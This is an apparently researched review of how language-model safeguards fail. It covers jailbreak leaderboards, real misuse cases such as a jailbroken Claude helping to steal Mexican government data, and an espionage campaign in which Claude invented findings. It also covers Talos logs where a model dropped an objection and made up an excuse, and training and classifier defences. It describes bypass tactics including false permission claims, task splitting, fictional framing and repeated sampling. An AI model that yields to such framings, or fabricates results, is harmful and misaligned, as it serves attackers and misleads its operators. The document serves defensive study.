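Timm and colleagues also sent each of the 360 requests ten times without disguise. Grok 4.5 gave harmful help at least once for 15 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol for one each, and Fable 5 for none. Repetition had worked for about half of a set of less specialised requests to Llama 2, a 2023 model, but that took 100 attempts. These results show that repetition is no longer a quick way to get help with weapons, even from a model that combinations of disguises break easily.

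Some of this resistance comes from filters in the developers' interfaces, which can reject a request before the model replies. Fable 5's interface rejected every plain request. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejected at least 97% of plain biological requests, at most 3% of chemical ones and none about the other three subjects. Biology was also the only subject in which no combination became a universal jailbreak on Gemini. The same was true of Grok 4.5, whose interface rejected more than 80% of plain biological requests.

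This pattern suggests that the filters, not refusal training, protected the two weaker models on biology. If refusal training had been enough, Gemini should have resisted attacks on explosives and hacking too. GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to explain, because its interface rejected at most a fifth of requests about chemistry, explosives or nuclear material, yet the model still had no universal jailbreaks. Other safeguards may have stepped in during or after the reply, or its training may have been better. The test treats each service as a whole, so it can't separate these explanations.

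The tested services can also change within weeks. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests. Anthropic kept the blocks on areas such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5 may still resist every combination in the leaderboard's test, but the July result predates this change.

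### The newest models and longer conversations

The latest models from OpenAI and Google resist most individual attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often one attempt, in a single message or a longer conversation, gets help with chemical or biological weapons. It covers three models released in November 2026.

| Target model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
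| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are for single attempts, so a persistent attacker could get help with a larger share of requests. Not all of the attacks are low-effort, because Gray Swan collects them from public competitions where people refine their prompts for prize money.

Testing only the finished service can miss a weakness in the model's refusal training. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of the model, some with OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off. An early version without the classifiers rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every one. The versions with full safeguards had refused these requests from the start. The requests were direct, so the result does not show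 how well the updated version's refusals withstand rewording.

Attacks spread over several turns can also reveal weaknesses that don't show up in single-message tests. In a comparison of 15 commercial models by Cisco, which sells security products, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 2.2% for single messages to 11.2% for attacks over several turns. Against GPT-5.4 it rose from 2.7% to 24.7%. The three Amazon Nova models resisted the longer attacks better than the single messages. Turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of the longer attacks by 45 percentage points. People using an app built on that model usually can't tell whether the developer has turned reasoning on.

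Another security vendor's rankings match the leaderboard's on the strongest and weakest developers. In its July index, where a higher score means better resistance to common attacks, F5 Labs (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 a 93 and Grok 4.3 a 16. A month later, it ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last. In July, F5 Labs also gave a 47 to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it considered nearly as capable as Claude Opus 4.8, so capability and resistance to jailbreaks evidently don't improve together.

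### Developer interfaces and consumer products

Both large studies tested the models through developer APIs, and chat apps can behave differently. Developers, unlike ordinary users of a chat app, can write the system prompt and invent earlier replies in which the model seems to have already complied. The leaderboard's building blocks include both techniques, but Timm and colleagues also describe each attack as a single user message with optional follow-ups, so it is unclear how many combinations relied on developer access.

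A consumer product may add a system prompt, filters and account monitoring. Franco did not model these and expects them to reduce the success rates. But features such as file uploads, web search and memory of earlier conversations could also give attackers new routes. Neither study measured how soon a provider would suspend someone who sent hundreds of disguised requests about weapons. The speed of suspension matters more for a random search than for a single persuasive rewording.

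The product may even answer with a different model. The technology blogger paddo (2026) writes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that a classifier on Fable 5 passed some difficult tasks to the older Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1, paddo adds, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. An attacker who triggers the classifier may therefore face a weaker target, and a test that discards replies from the fallback model would miss those successes.

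An attacker can avoid the provider's safeguards on an open-weight model by running it on a private computer. To account for this, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) bases its safety index on tests of commercial models through their developers' own interfaces and of open-weight models run locally without safety classifiers. The scores reflect what a determined user could get from each model, but they can't show whose refusal training is better because they compare protected services with unprotected models.

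## Reports of misuse by real users

People have got past chatbots' refusals and used the chatbots to break into networks, monitor dissidents and build malware. Most of them gave a false purpose, split up the task or asked again in a different way. Nearly all the published accounts come from AI companies, security firms and parties to lawsuits, all of whom have a stake in how readers understand the incidents.

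### The theft of Mexican government data

The best-documented case is a series of break-ins at Mexican government agencies. Gambit Security, an Israeli cybersecurity company, discovered the break-ins because the attacker had left long conversations with Claude where outsiders could find them. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026), one person compromised nine agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, using 1,088 prompts that led Claude to run 5,317 commands. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* attributes the attack to a small group instead.

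Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes an attacker who asked Claude to test the federal tax authority's systems for weaknesses, claiming to be pursuing a bug bounty, a reward organisations pay for reports of security flaws. Claude objected when the instructions included deleting logs, and replied that an honest bug hunter would need to document the work. The attacker then stopped arguing and supplied a detailed written plan, which Claude followed. According to Gambit, getting past the refusals took 40 minutes, but Claude continued to refuse some requests throughout the campaign.

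The false purpose alone was apparently not enough, since Claude refused the request even with it. The attacker succeeded by changing the form of the request. Adapting to a refusal this way amounts to searching by hand for a prompt that works, so the attack was not strictly low-effort, but the jailbreak itself needed no special software or access to the model's internals.

Gambit says the attacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. It isn't clear what the attacker did with the data. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems. Gambit published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a commercial reason to attract attention. The misuse of the model is better established than the size of the theft, because Anthropic investigated,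 banned the accounts and confirmed that the attacker had jailbroken Claude.

The role of OpenAI's models is less certain. OpenAI told reporters that its tools had refused the attacker's attempts to violate its usage policies, and that it had also banned the accounts. Gambit reports that the attacker used GPT-4.1 to analyse data from 305 internal servers and produce 2,597 reports. Both claims could be true if the model refused openly malicious requests but treated analysing stolen files as ordinary office work.

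### A state-linked spying campaign

Lying about the purpose of the requests seems to have mattered more in an earlier campaign, which Anthropic detected in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping to test defences. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own.

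The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also made the work harder by exaggerating and sometimes inventing findings, such as login details that did not work. Anthropic banned the accounts over ten days, notified affected organisations and improved its classifiers for detecting cyberattacks.

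This case is weaker evidence about refusals than the Mexican one. Anthropic says the operators had to persuade Claude to take part, but it does not describe any request that Claude first refused and later accepted. Check Point Research notes that independent researchers disputed the report because it gave no technical traces they could check. The attack also took technical skill. The cover story was simple, but the group had built its own system to run many copies of Claude at once.

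### Later cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In several of them, Claude or its safeguards stopped some requests, but the users found another way to continue.

| Operation | What Claude or its safeguards stopped | What the users did next | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance linked to Chinese security agencies | A report on suppressing unrest | Prompted Claude again | Guidance naming ten private citizens to target for "control" |
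| Election manipulation aimed at Malaysia | Several requests, including one for defamatory political material | Negotiated milder wording | A platform with about 1,000 fake accounts, but no sign that it reached real communities |
| Spyware aimed at people in Iran | Nine out of ten openly malicious requests | Split the work into smaller tasks | Phishing pages and surveillance software |
| Guided weapons in Yemen | Many requests, but not all | Hid the purpose and divided the work between sessions | A rocket test that apparently failed |

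The Chinese case comes closest to simple persistence. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude correctly refused at first and then complied after further prompting, but doesn't say how much the wording changed or whether the authorities acted against the ten people. In a related operation, Claude helped across many sessions and the safeguards didn't intervene, so those users didn't need a jailbreak.

The Iranian case shows why a high refusal rate can be misleading. If a test had included only the openly malicious requests, Claude would have refused 90% of them. But the user could describe much of the same project as ordinary web development, and the safeguards were less consistent when the user sent the work in pieces. Most of the earlier experiments measure whether a model answers one harmful request, so they would miss harm spread across many requests that each look innocent.

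One AI lab searched for weaknesses much more systematically. It was trying to copy Claude's abilities without permission, and sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the model's hidden reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the lab reused the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. This was not a jailbreak in the usual sense, because the lab wanted training data rather than help with a dangerous task, but it shows that an organisation will accept thousands of failures to find a few reusable methods.

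All of these cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Apart from one case of unauthorised copying, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models. Stronger safeguards may explain this, but these newer models were also available for less of the period, and Anthropic can only report the misuse it detected.

### A disputed case about self-harm

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had used ChatGPT for months, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, as Watwe (2025) reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they say their son began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and describe the chatbot as "always validating". They allege it helped him plan his death.

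As part of its defence, OpenAI told the court that Adam Raine had repeatedly bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* (2025). The Wikipedia article *Raine v. OpenAI* gives the more specific claim that he tricked ChatGPT by pretending that his requests were for a character. OpenAI also said that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, in a statement summarised in MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

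The family's lawyer rejects this defence. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* reports the lawyer's statement that OpenAI had no explanation for the last hours of the boy's life, when ChatGPT allegedly gave him a pep talk and offered to write a suicide note. OpenAI says the complaint quoted the conversations selectively. It submitted the transcripts to the court under seal, LexisNexis reports, so the public can't check how the fictional framing arose or whether it changed the replies.

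Even if OpenAI's description is accurate, it doesn't settle who was responsible. Anyone can claim to be writing fiction, and a safeguard that can be bypassed with that claim offers little protection to a user in distress. In Larsen's repeated tests on small open models, refusals of requests about self-harm were unusually stable, but those tests used single requests with no fictional purpose, not months of conversation.

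On the day the lawsuit was filed, OpenAI published plans to improve how ChatGPT blocks content and to make emergency services easier to reach. It later added protections for teenagers. Seven more lawsuits followed, concerning three other suicides and four users who, according to the suits, had psychotic episodes brought on by AI.

### Prompt logs left by attackers

Individual cases reach the public because they are unusual. In 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, examined a broader collection of cases, using prompt logs that malicious users had left on machines running tools such as Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini. Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes what these users typed to get help.

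Talos found that users usually just told the model they had permission. Many claimed to own the equipment they were attacking, and others described the work as a bug bounty or a hacking competition. Some split a risky task across sessions, or saved a general statement of permission in the assistant's memory to avoid repeating it. Talos found no sophisticated encodings or other elaborate tricks.

In one log, a user was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model warned that the recipients had not agreed to receive the emails and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The user replied that the addresses came from a website he had once run. The model accepted this without evidence, dropped its objection and invented an explanation for file names that suggested they came from somewhere else.

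Claims to own a server are hard for a model to assess because the same request can be legitimate or criminal. A company may ask for an attack on its own server to find weaknesses, and someone trying to break into another person's server may use identical words. Many benchmark requests are harmful whoever sends them, so success rates on those benchmarks may be a poor guide to how often false claims of ownership work.

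Models sometimes kept refusing. They often asked novice bug hunters for proof of permission, although users occasionally changed the answer by repeating that the work was for a bug bounty. In another log, a model increasingly resisted helping someone build a tool to flood websites with traffic, but it had already supplied the basic program.

Talos concludes that safeguards gave little protection on any platform. The logs only weakly support that conclusion, because Talos doesn't give the number of users or the share of requests that models refused. The logs also cover only people who left them behind, some of whom may have been legitimate security testers. They are good evidence of what attackers try, but they can't provide a success rate to compare with those from the experiments.

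### How common misuse is, and how much the models help

No public figure shows how often real users get past refusals. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but that number depends on how well the company detects offenders. To calculate a rate, Anthropic would also need to know how many people tried and how many succeeded unnoticed. The company describes the cases in its September 2026 report as its most notable and novel, not as typical.

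Discovering misuse can depend on luck. Anthropic found the Chinese spying campaign through its own monitoring, while Gambit found the Mexican one because the attacker was careless with the conversations. A more careful attacker running a model on a private computer might have left no evidence for either company to find.

It is also hard to tell whether an attack would have failed without the model. Claude did about 75% of the remote hacking in Mexico, according to Gambit, but skilled attackers might have done that work themselves, more slowly or against fewer targets. Anthropic tries to judge how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of each operation, but it has no similar attack without AI to compare it with.

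Attackers can also switch models. Talos describes a user who tried at length to persuade a model to probe apps on the messaging service Telegram, then switched to a model without refusal training, which did the work quickly. Anthropic found a platform for life-science researchers that automatically sent requests to a more permissive competitor if Claude would refuse them. In such cases, a refusal delays the attacker or leaves them with a worse answer, but may not prevent the harm.

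Anthropic and Talos differ on how much skill an attacker still needs. Anthropic writes that people no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks, citing an activist who gained access to at least 14 organisations. Talos found that novices could produce working malicious tools but struggled to improve or repair them, while experts achieved far more. Anthropic selected notable cases, which favours successful attackers, so the Talos logs are probably a better guide to what a beginner can do. In both collections, a plausible sentence was often enough to get past a refusal, but using the model's help to cause serious harm usually took persistence, technical knowledge or both.

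## Experiments on why refusal training leaves gaps

Refusal training seems to fail because it can conflict with training to follow instructions, covers only some of the ways to word a request, and acts mainly on the first few words of a reply. The first two causes best explain why rewording works, and the third why repetition does. Newer training methods have blocked most attacks in tests on several models, but those tests did not include long runs of random changes.

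### Competing goals and unfamiliar inputs

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations for these gaps. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text and follow instructions as well as to be safe, so an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction. The second is mismatched generalization. A model's initial training covers many more kinds of text than its safety training does, so the model may understand an unusual request without having learned to refuse it.

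Experiments to test these ideas used about 30 attacks on 32 requests taken or adapted from the developers' safety tests, and the replies were labelled by hand. Some attacks had a control that differed only in the feature thought to make the attack work.

| Attack | GPT-4 (2023) | Claude v1.3 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged request | 3% | 0% |
| Instruction to open the reply with an agreeable phrase | 22% | 0% |
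| Control: open with a neutral greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Rules against the usual wording of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| Control: the same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Request and reply in a standard text encoding | 34% | 38% |
| Largest combination of disguises | 94% | 81% |

The controls support the competing objectives explanation, though the test used only 32 requests, so 22% and 6% represent seven requests and two. The encoding results support mismatched generalization. On the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the encoding attack succeeded only 3% of the time, and most replies were unclear because the model couldn't read the request. A more capable model can therefore be vulnerable to attacks that a weaker one can't understand.

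Wei and colleagues had no access to the training data of these commercial models, so they could confirm their explanations only indirectly. They also labeled replies by whether they were on topic and did not score their accuracy.

The competing objectives hypothesis predicts that rewording will work when it supplies a reason to help, as persuasion and role-play do. The mismatched generalization hypothesis predicts that unusual rewordings and garbled spelling will both work. It also fits the past-tense attack, which stopped working on GPT-3.5 Turbo after fine-tuning on enough past-tense examples. But it doesn't explain why one garbled version of a request succeeds when hundreds of equally unfamiliar versions fail.

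### The first few words of a reply

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with the versions that had no safety training. They measured how much the two versions of each model differed at each token of a harmful answer, and found that most of the difference was in the first few tokens.

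The opening of a reply strongly affected the rest. When researchers made the version of Llama 2 without refusal training begin with a stock refusal phrase, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%. When they gave the chat version the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it gave harmful help 42.1% of the time.

For a request $x$ and a harmful reply $h$ whose first token is $h_1$, the probability of the reply is

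$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\cdot\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1).$$

Training can make a complete harmful answer unlikely by lowering only the chance that the model starts one. Suppose a model starts a harmful answer 1% of the time and finishes 90% of the answers it starts. A single attempt succeeds 0.9% of the time, but 100 attempts have about a 60% chance of at least one success. If training also taught the model to break off nine out of ten harmful answers it starts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would fall to about 10%.

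Qi and colleagues suggest that the usual training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example replies don't write ones that start by giving harmful instructions and then refuse. During reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one.

Researchers tested a remedy by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, on 256 harmful requests. Half of the times a request was drawn for training, the reply began with part of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal.

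| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varying the sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Supplying the first five tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |

The sampling attack, by Huang and colleagues, resends an unchanged request under different settings, so the drop in its success rate is direct evidence about repetition. The model's answers to ordinary requests remained nearly as good, winning 49.5% of comparisons with a reference model instead of 51.8%. That comparison is a poor test of over-refusal because it doesn't focus on harmless requests that look dangerous.

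This explanation predicts that repetition will work whenever sampling occasionally produces a harmful opening. It could also explain why random changes work at temperature 0, if a small change in spelling is enough to alter the most probable first word, but the experiment did not test that. It explains why a model continues after a harmful opening, but not why changing the tense of a request would produce one, and it doesn't predict which rewordings will work.

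Alignment was shallow in Llama 2, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes it as still shallow in current models. The paper trains a model to write an assessment and a decision before it replies, which spreads the effect of the training across the whole assessment instead of concentrating it in the opening words.

### A direction for refusal

A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, called activations, and a direction is a fixed pattern across those numbers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found one direction that strongly influenced refusal in each of 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Suppressing this direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga.

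This suggests that refusal can depend on a fairly simple internal signal, which a prompt might weaken. On Qwen 1.8B, a suffix tuned by gradient search reduced the signal to about its level on harmless requests. Parts of the model that normally attend to the harmful request attended to the suffix instead. Random suffixes of the same length left the signal high.

The result for random suffixes is weak evidence that random changes don't usually work by suppressing this signal. But it is an average over 128 requests and could hide an occasional success, which is all Best-of-N needs. Arditi and colleagues studied only one tuned suffix on one small model, and caution that their findings may not extend to commercial models. They also don't know whether the direction represents refusal itself or something else, such as harm or danger.

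According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, later work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that many directions can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing, and showed that a jailbreak can stop a model from refusing a request it still represents as harmful.

Rewording may therefore work in two ways. In tests by Ding and colleagues, models classed nearly all the reworded questions as general requests for knowledge, so they apparently missed any harmful aim. OpenAI's o1 models, however, often noted that a past-tense question might be harmful and answered it anyway. Better recognition of harm would help in the first case but not necessarily in the second.

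Unusual spelling may involve another mechanism. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) examines requests in rewritten scripts, such as English with some letters replaced by numbers and symbols. On Llama 3.2 3B, suppressing the refusal direction for Arabic removed 51% of refusals in English. On the models with one to four billion parameters, suppressing the direction for English removed at most 2% of refusals of the rewritten English. These figures count refusal phrases, not harmful help. The effect of suppressing a direction carried over better between two languages than between two ways of spelling one language, which is consistent with the view that safety training covers some forms of text and misses others.

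Rewording and random changes could each work by altering the signal along a single direction, but the existence of that direction isn't enough to predict whether either will succeed. To test whether they work this way, researchers would have to measure the signal for successful and failed versions of the same request.

### Reasoning about written policies

One way to improve refusals is to teach a model the rules behind them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company did this for its o-series models. It first trained a model to be helpful, then gave it OpenAI's safety policies in the prompt and collected replies in which it reasoned about them. It removed the policies from the prompts before fine-tuning on those replies, so the model had to learn the rules and recall them when needed. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning with a reward model that had access to the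 policies.

OpenAI says that o1 resisted more jailbreaks than GPT-4o while declining fewer harmless requests, but the announcement's text doesn't include the size of either gain. In the past-tense study, which was done outside OpenAI, the attack succeeded on half of the requests to o1-preview within 20 attempts, even according to the stricter judge.

*STAIR* (2025) tried to reproduce the method on open reasoning models, using 25,000 safety prompts and policies drafted with the help of o1-preview. Afterwards, the models refused plain harmful requests more often but remained vulnerable to jailbreaks. The reproduction used only supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show what OpenAI's reinforcement learning adds.

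### Rewarding safe answers

OpenAI's later method, safe completions, shifts training away from judging the user's intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* illustrates the problem with the earlier approach using two versions of a technical question about igniting fireworks. The older o3 model fully answered the neutral version and refused the more suspicious one, although the information requested was the same.

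The new method scores each reply for helpfulness, $h$, and safety, $s$, both from 0 to 1, and multiplies them:

$$r=h\cdot s.$$

A detailed but dangerous answer with $h=0.9$ and $s=0$ scores 0, while a safe partial answer with $h=0.5$ and $s=1$ scores 0.5. An unexplained refusal scores low because it is unhelpful. Disguising the user's purpose should therefore matter less, as long as the model can still tell which details are dangerous.

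OpenAI trained one model to refuse and another with the new method, kept the rest of their training the same, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new method made replies safer when the user's intent was unclear and left overall safety about the same when the intent was plainly malicious. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, though OpenAI thinks the additional failures were less severe. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found the new model's replies more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

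The gains were larger between o3 and GPT-5, but those models also differ in many other ways. GPT-5 was safer by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and by 10 points on malicious ones. Among unsafe replies about biological risks, the share rated moderately or highly harmful fell from 42.7% to 14.7%. Making failures less severe helps against repeated attempts, because a successful attempt may then yield less usable help.

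The evaluation used prompts from ordinary use, so it is weak evidence of how the model handles determined attackers. In the later tests by He and colleagues, tree search succeeded on half of the requests to GPT-5. OpenAI also reports helpfulness instead of an over-refusal rate. Higher helpfulness suggests that harmless users get better answers, but it doesn't show how many are still refused.

### Identifying the aim of a request

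In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) trained models to write down the intention behind every request before answering it. For the two open models, they used 100 disguised harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. The table gives attack success rates on 100 JailbreakBench requests before this training, after it, and after ordinary extra safety training, which used undisguised harmful requests.

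| Attack and training | Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | Qwen2.5 7B (2024) | GPT-4.1 mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, original model | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| PAIR, ordinary extra safety training | 98% | 100% | 96% |
| PAIR, intent training | 19% | 22% | 40% |
| Nested fiction, original model | 49% | 63% | 86% |
| Nested fiction, ordinary extra safety training | 37% | 5% | 69% |
| Nested fiction, intent training | 0% | 6% | 0% |

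Nested fiction is a fixed template, so these results suggest that intent training can stop at least one low-effort attack almost completely. It was less effective against attacks that search for a working prompt. One such attack, which uses up to 200 steps per request, still succeeded on 49% of requests to Qwen.

The method caused few problems for harmless users. On 250 harmless requests with alarming words, over-refusal fell on Llama and GPT-4.1 mini, while ordinary safety training raised it substantially. Accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks changed by between −4.8 and +1.9 percentage points. However, a single model judged the attacks, and Yeo and colleagues didn't test past-tense questions or Best-of-N.

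### Making disguised requests look familiar

The strongest results from 2026 come from training a model to process a disguised request as it would the plain version. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two forms of this in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. One trains the model to give the same reply to both versions. The other, activation consistency training, trains it to produce matching internal activations for both. Training on replies worked better against jailbreaks on the Gemma and Gemini models tested.

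Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, got the opposite result on five open reasoning models. For a plain request $p$ and its disguised version $p'$, their method minimises

$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\left\lVert h_\theta(p')_{\ell,t}-h_0(p)_{\ell,t}\right\rVert^2,$$

where $h_\theta$ stands for the activations of the model in training and $h_0$ for those of the original model. The sum covers every layer $\ell$ and the last few token positions $t$ before the reply, where both prompts contain the same formatting text. If the two sets of activations match there, the model begins its reply as if it had read the plain request.

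Training on about 100 pairs of harmful requests and 100 harmless requests was enough to cut the success rate of prepared jailbreaks to 4% or less on four of the five models. In a harder test, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each model. These attackers succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the original models, but almost never against three of the five after activation training. Training the models to match replies protected them less reliably.

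The difference from the earlier study may come from reasoning. A reasoning model trained to match replies has to learn from hundreds or thousands of tokens of its own reasoning, while activation training acts only at the point where the reply begins. In one example, Shah and colleagues replaced the trained Qwen3-8B's reasoning with text in which the model had already agreed to help, and it still refused.

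Activation training reduced scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by a few points. MMLU contains few questions that resemble harmful requests, so these scores don't rule out a rise in over-refusal. The method also can work only if the model already refuses the plain version of a disguised request.

### Missing examples or a lasting limit

These results support the view that the gaps come largely from missing training data, but the kind of data matters more than the amount. Adding more ordinary safety training did almost nothing to stop PAIR, while training on 100 disguised requests with stated intentions cut PAIR's success rate by more than half on all three models. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) found that even training on trick questions made models harder to jailbreak in most settings. According to its theory, the benefit depends on how closely the surface changes in training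 resemble those in the attack.

That dependence is also the main weakness of relying on more examples. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, probably because Anthropic had trained it on similar prompts, yet for every request, at least one of their other attacks worked. Attackers can also combine disguises, and developers can't train on every combination. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that a model can resist several techniques separately and still fail when an attacker combines them.

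Training models to refuse more harmful requests can also make them refuse more harmless ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces this over-refusal to cues that models learn from harmful training examples and then find in harmless requests. The trick questions also increased over-refusal, but intent training reduced it on two of the three models. The trade-off therefore depends on the method and may be avoidable.

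The arguments that refusal training will always leave gaps are mostly mathematical. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, within a simplified framework, that if a model has any chance of behaving badly, some prompt can bring out that behaviour, with a probability that rises with the prompt's length. *Mission Impossible* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that safety training leaves harmful knowledge in the model. Neither paper shows that an attacker could find such a prompt with little effort.

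*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) proves that no single model can exactly match both an ideal function for safe behaviour on harmful inputs and a different ideal function for useful behaviour on harmless inputs. The proof treats a model's behaviour as a very smooth (analytic) function of the input. The values of such a function in one small region fix its values everywhere in a connected space. But the function can still come very close to two different targets in separate regions, so the proof doesn't establish how many errors a well-trained model must make.

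A model that samples its replies has a simpler limit, because unlimited attempts would eventually produce any reply with a nonzero probability. Whether this matters in practice depends on how small that probability is. Cutting the success rate per attempt from 1% to 0.01% raises the number of attempts needed for a 50% chance of success from 69 to about 6,900. At a success rate of one in a billion, 10,000 attempts would have only a 0.001% chance of succeeding.

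Better training could therefore make low-effort attacks impractical, though not impossible. The experiments with deeper refusals, stated intentions and matched activations show that success rates can fall substantially on the models tested. They don't show whether thousands of random variants would still fail, or whether the protection would survive later training, which made Tulu 3 easier to jailbreak. Researchers would still need to run Best-of-N for thousands of attempts on the retrained models, try rewordings that the training left out, and measure over-refusal on the same versions.

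## Trials of safeguards added around the model

A company that runs its own model can add safeguards outside it, such as classifiers that block dangerous text and bans for customers who repeatedly try to get it. Since 2025, classifiers have made universal jailbreaks for biological and chemical weapons take much longer to find, and the cheapest designs turn away few ordinary users. But the classifiers cover only a few subjects, and government testers keep finding ways past the leading systems.

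### What each safeguard changes

An attacker's prospects depend on the chance of success per attempt, the number of attempts and the cost of being caught.

| Safeguard | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| Input classifier | Lowers the chance per attempt |
| Output classifier | Lowers the chance per attempt and can cut a harmful reply short |
| Screening of whole conversations | Lowers the chance per attempt, especially for requests sent in pieces |
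| Rate limit | Limits the number of attempts in a given time |
| Account ban | Limits attempts per account and raises the price of being caught |
| Rapid retraining | Lowers the chance per attempt for attacks the provider knows about |

An attack on a model with an added classifier has to get past both the model's refusal training and the classifier. If the model complies with 10% of attempts and the classifier misses 10%, only 1% get through, assuming their mistakes are unrelated. But a rewording that gets past the refusal training may also get past the classifier, as past-tense questions did with o1's input filters.

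A rate limit only delays a patient attacker, but a ban takes away their account. OpenAI relies on such obstacles in its system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document published with the model. It is less concerned about a single harmful reply than about persistent probing, because someone making a biological weapon would probably need help with many steps, and frequent refusals or bans would hinder them.

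Monitoring can also lower particular users' chances of jailbreaking a model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. If suspicious requests lead to a flag, each failed attempt could make the next one less likely to work.

### A tenfold reduction, with and without a limit

Suppose an attack works on 1% of attempts and a new classifier cuts this to 0.1%. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the formula for repeated attempts gives these chances of at least one success.

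| Attempts allowed | Without the classifier | With the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

Without a limit on attempts, the classifier only delays the attacker. It raises the number of attempts needed for a 50% chance of success from 69 to 693, which a program could send in an afternoon. If the provider bans each account after 50 attempts, the classifier cuts the chance of success per account from about 40% to 5%. An attacker who keeps opening new accounts would need about 20 on average instead of two or three.

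Zhang and colleagues confirmed in July 2026 that a defence can stop almost every single attempt and still fail against someone who keeps trying.

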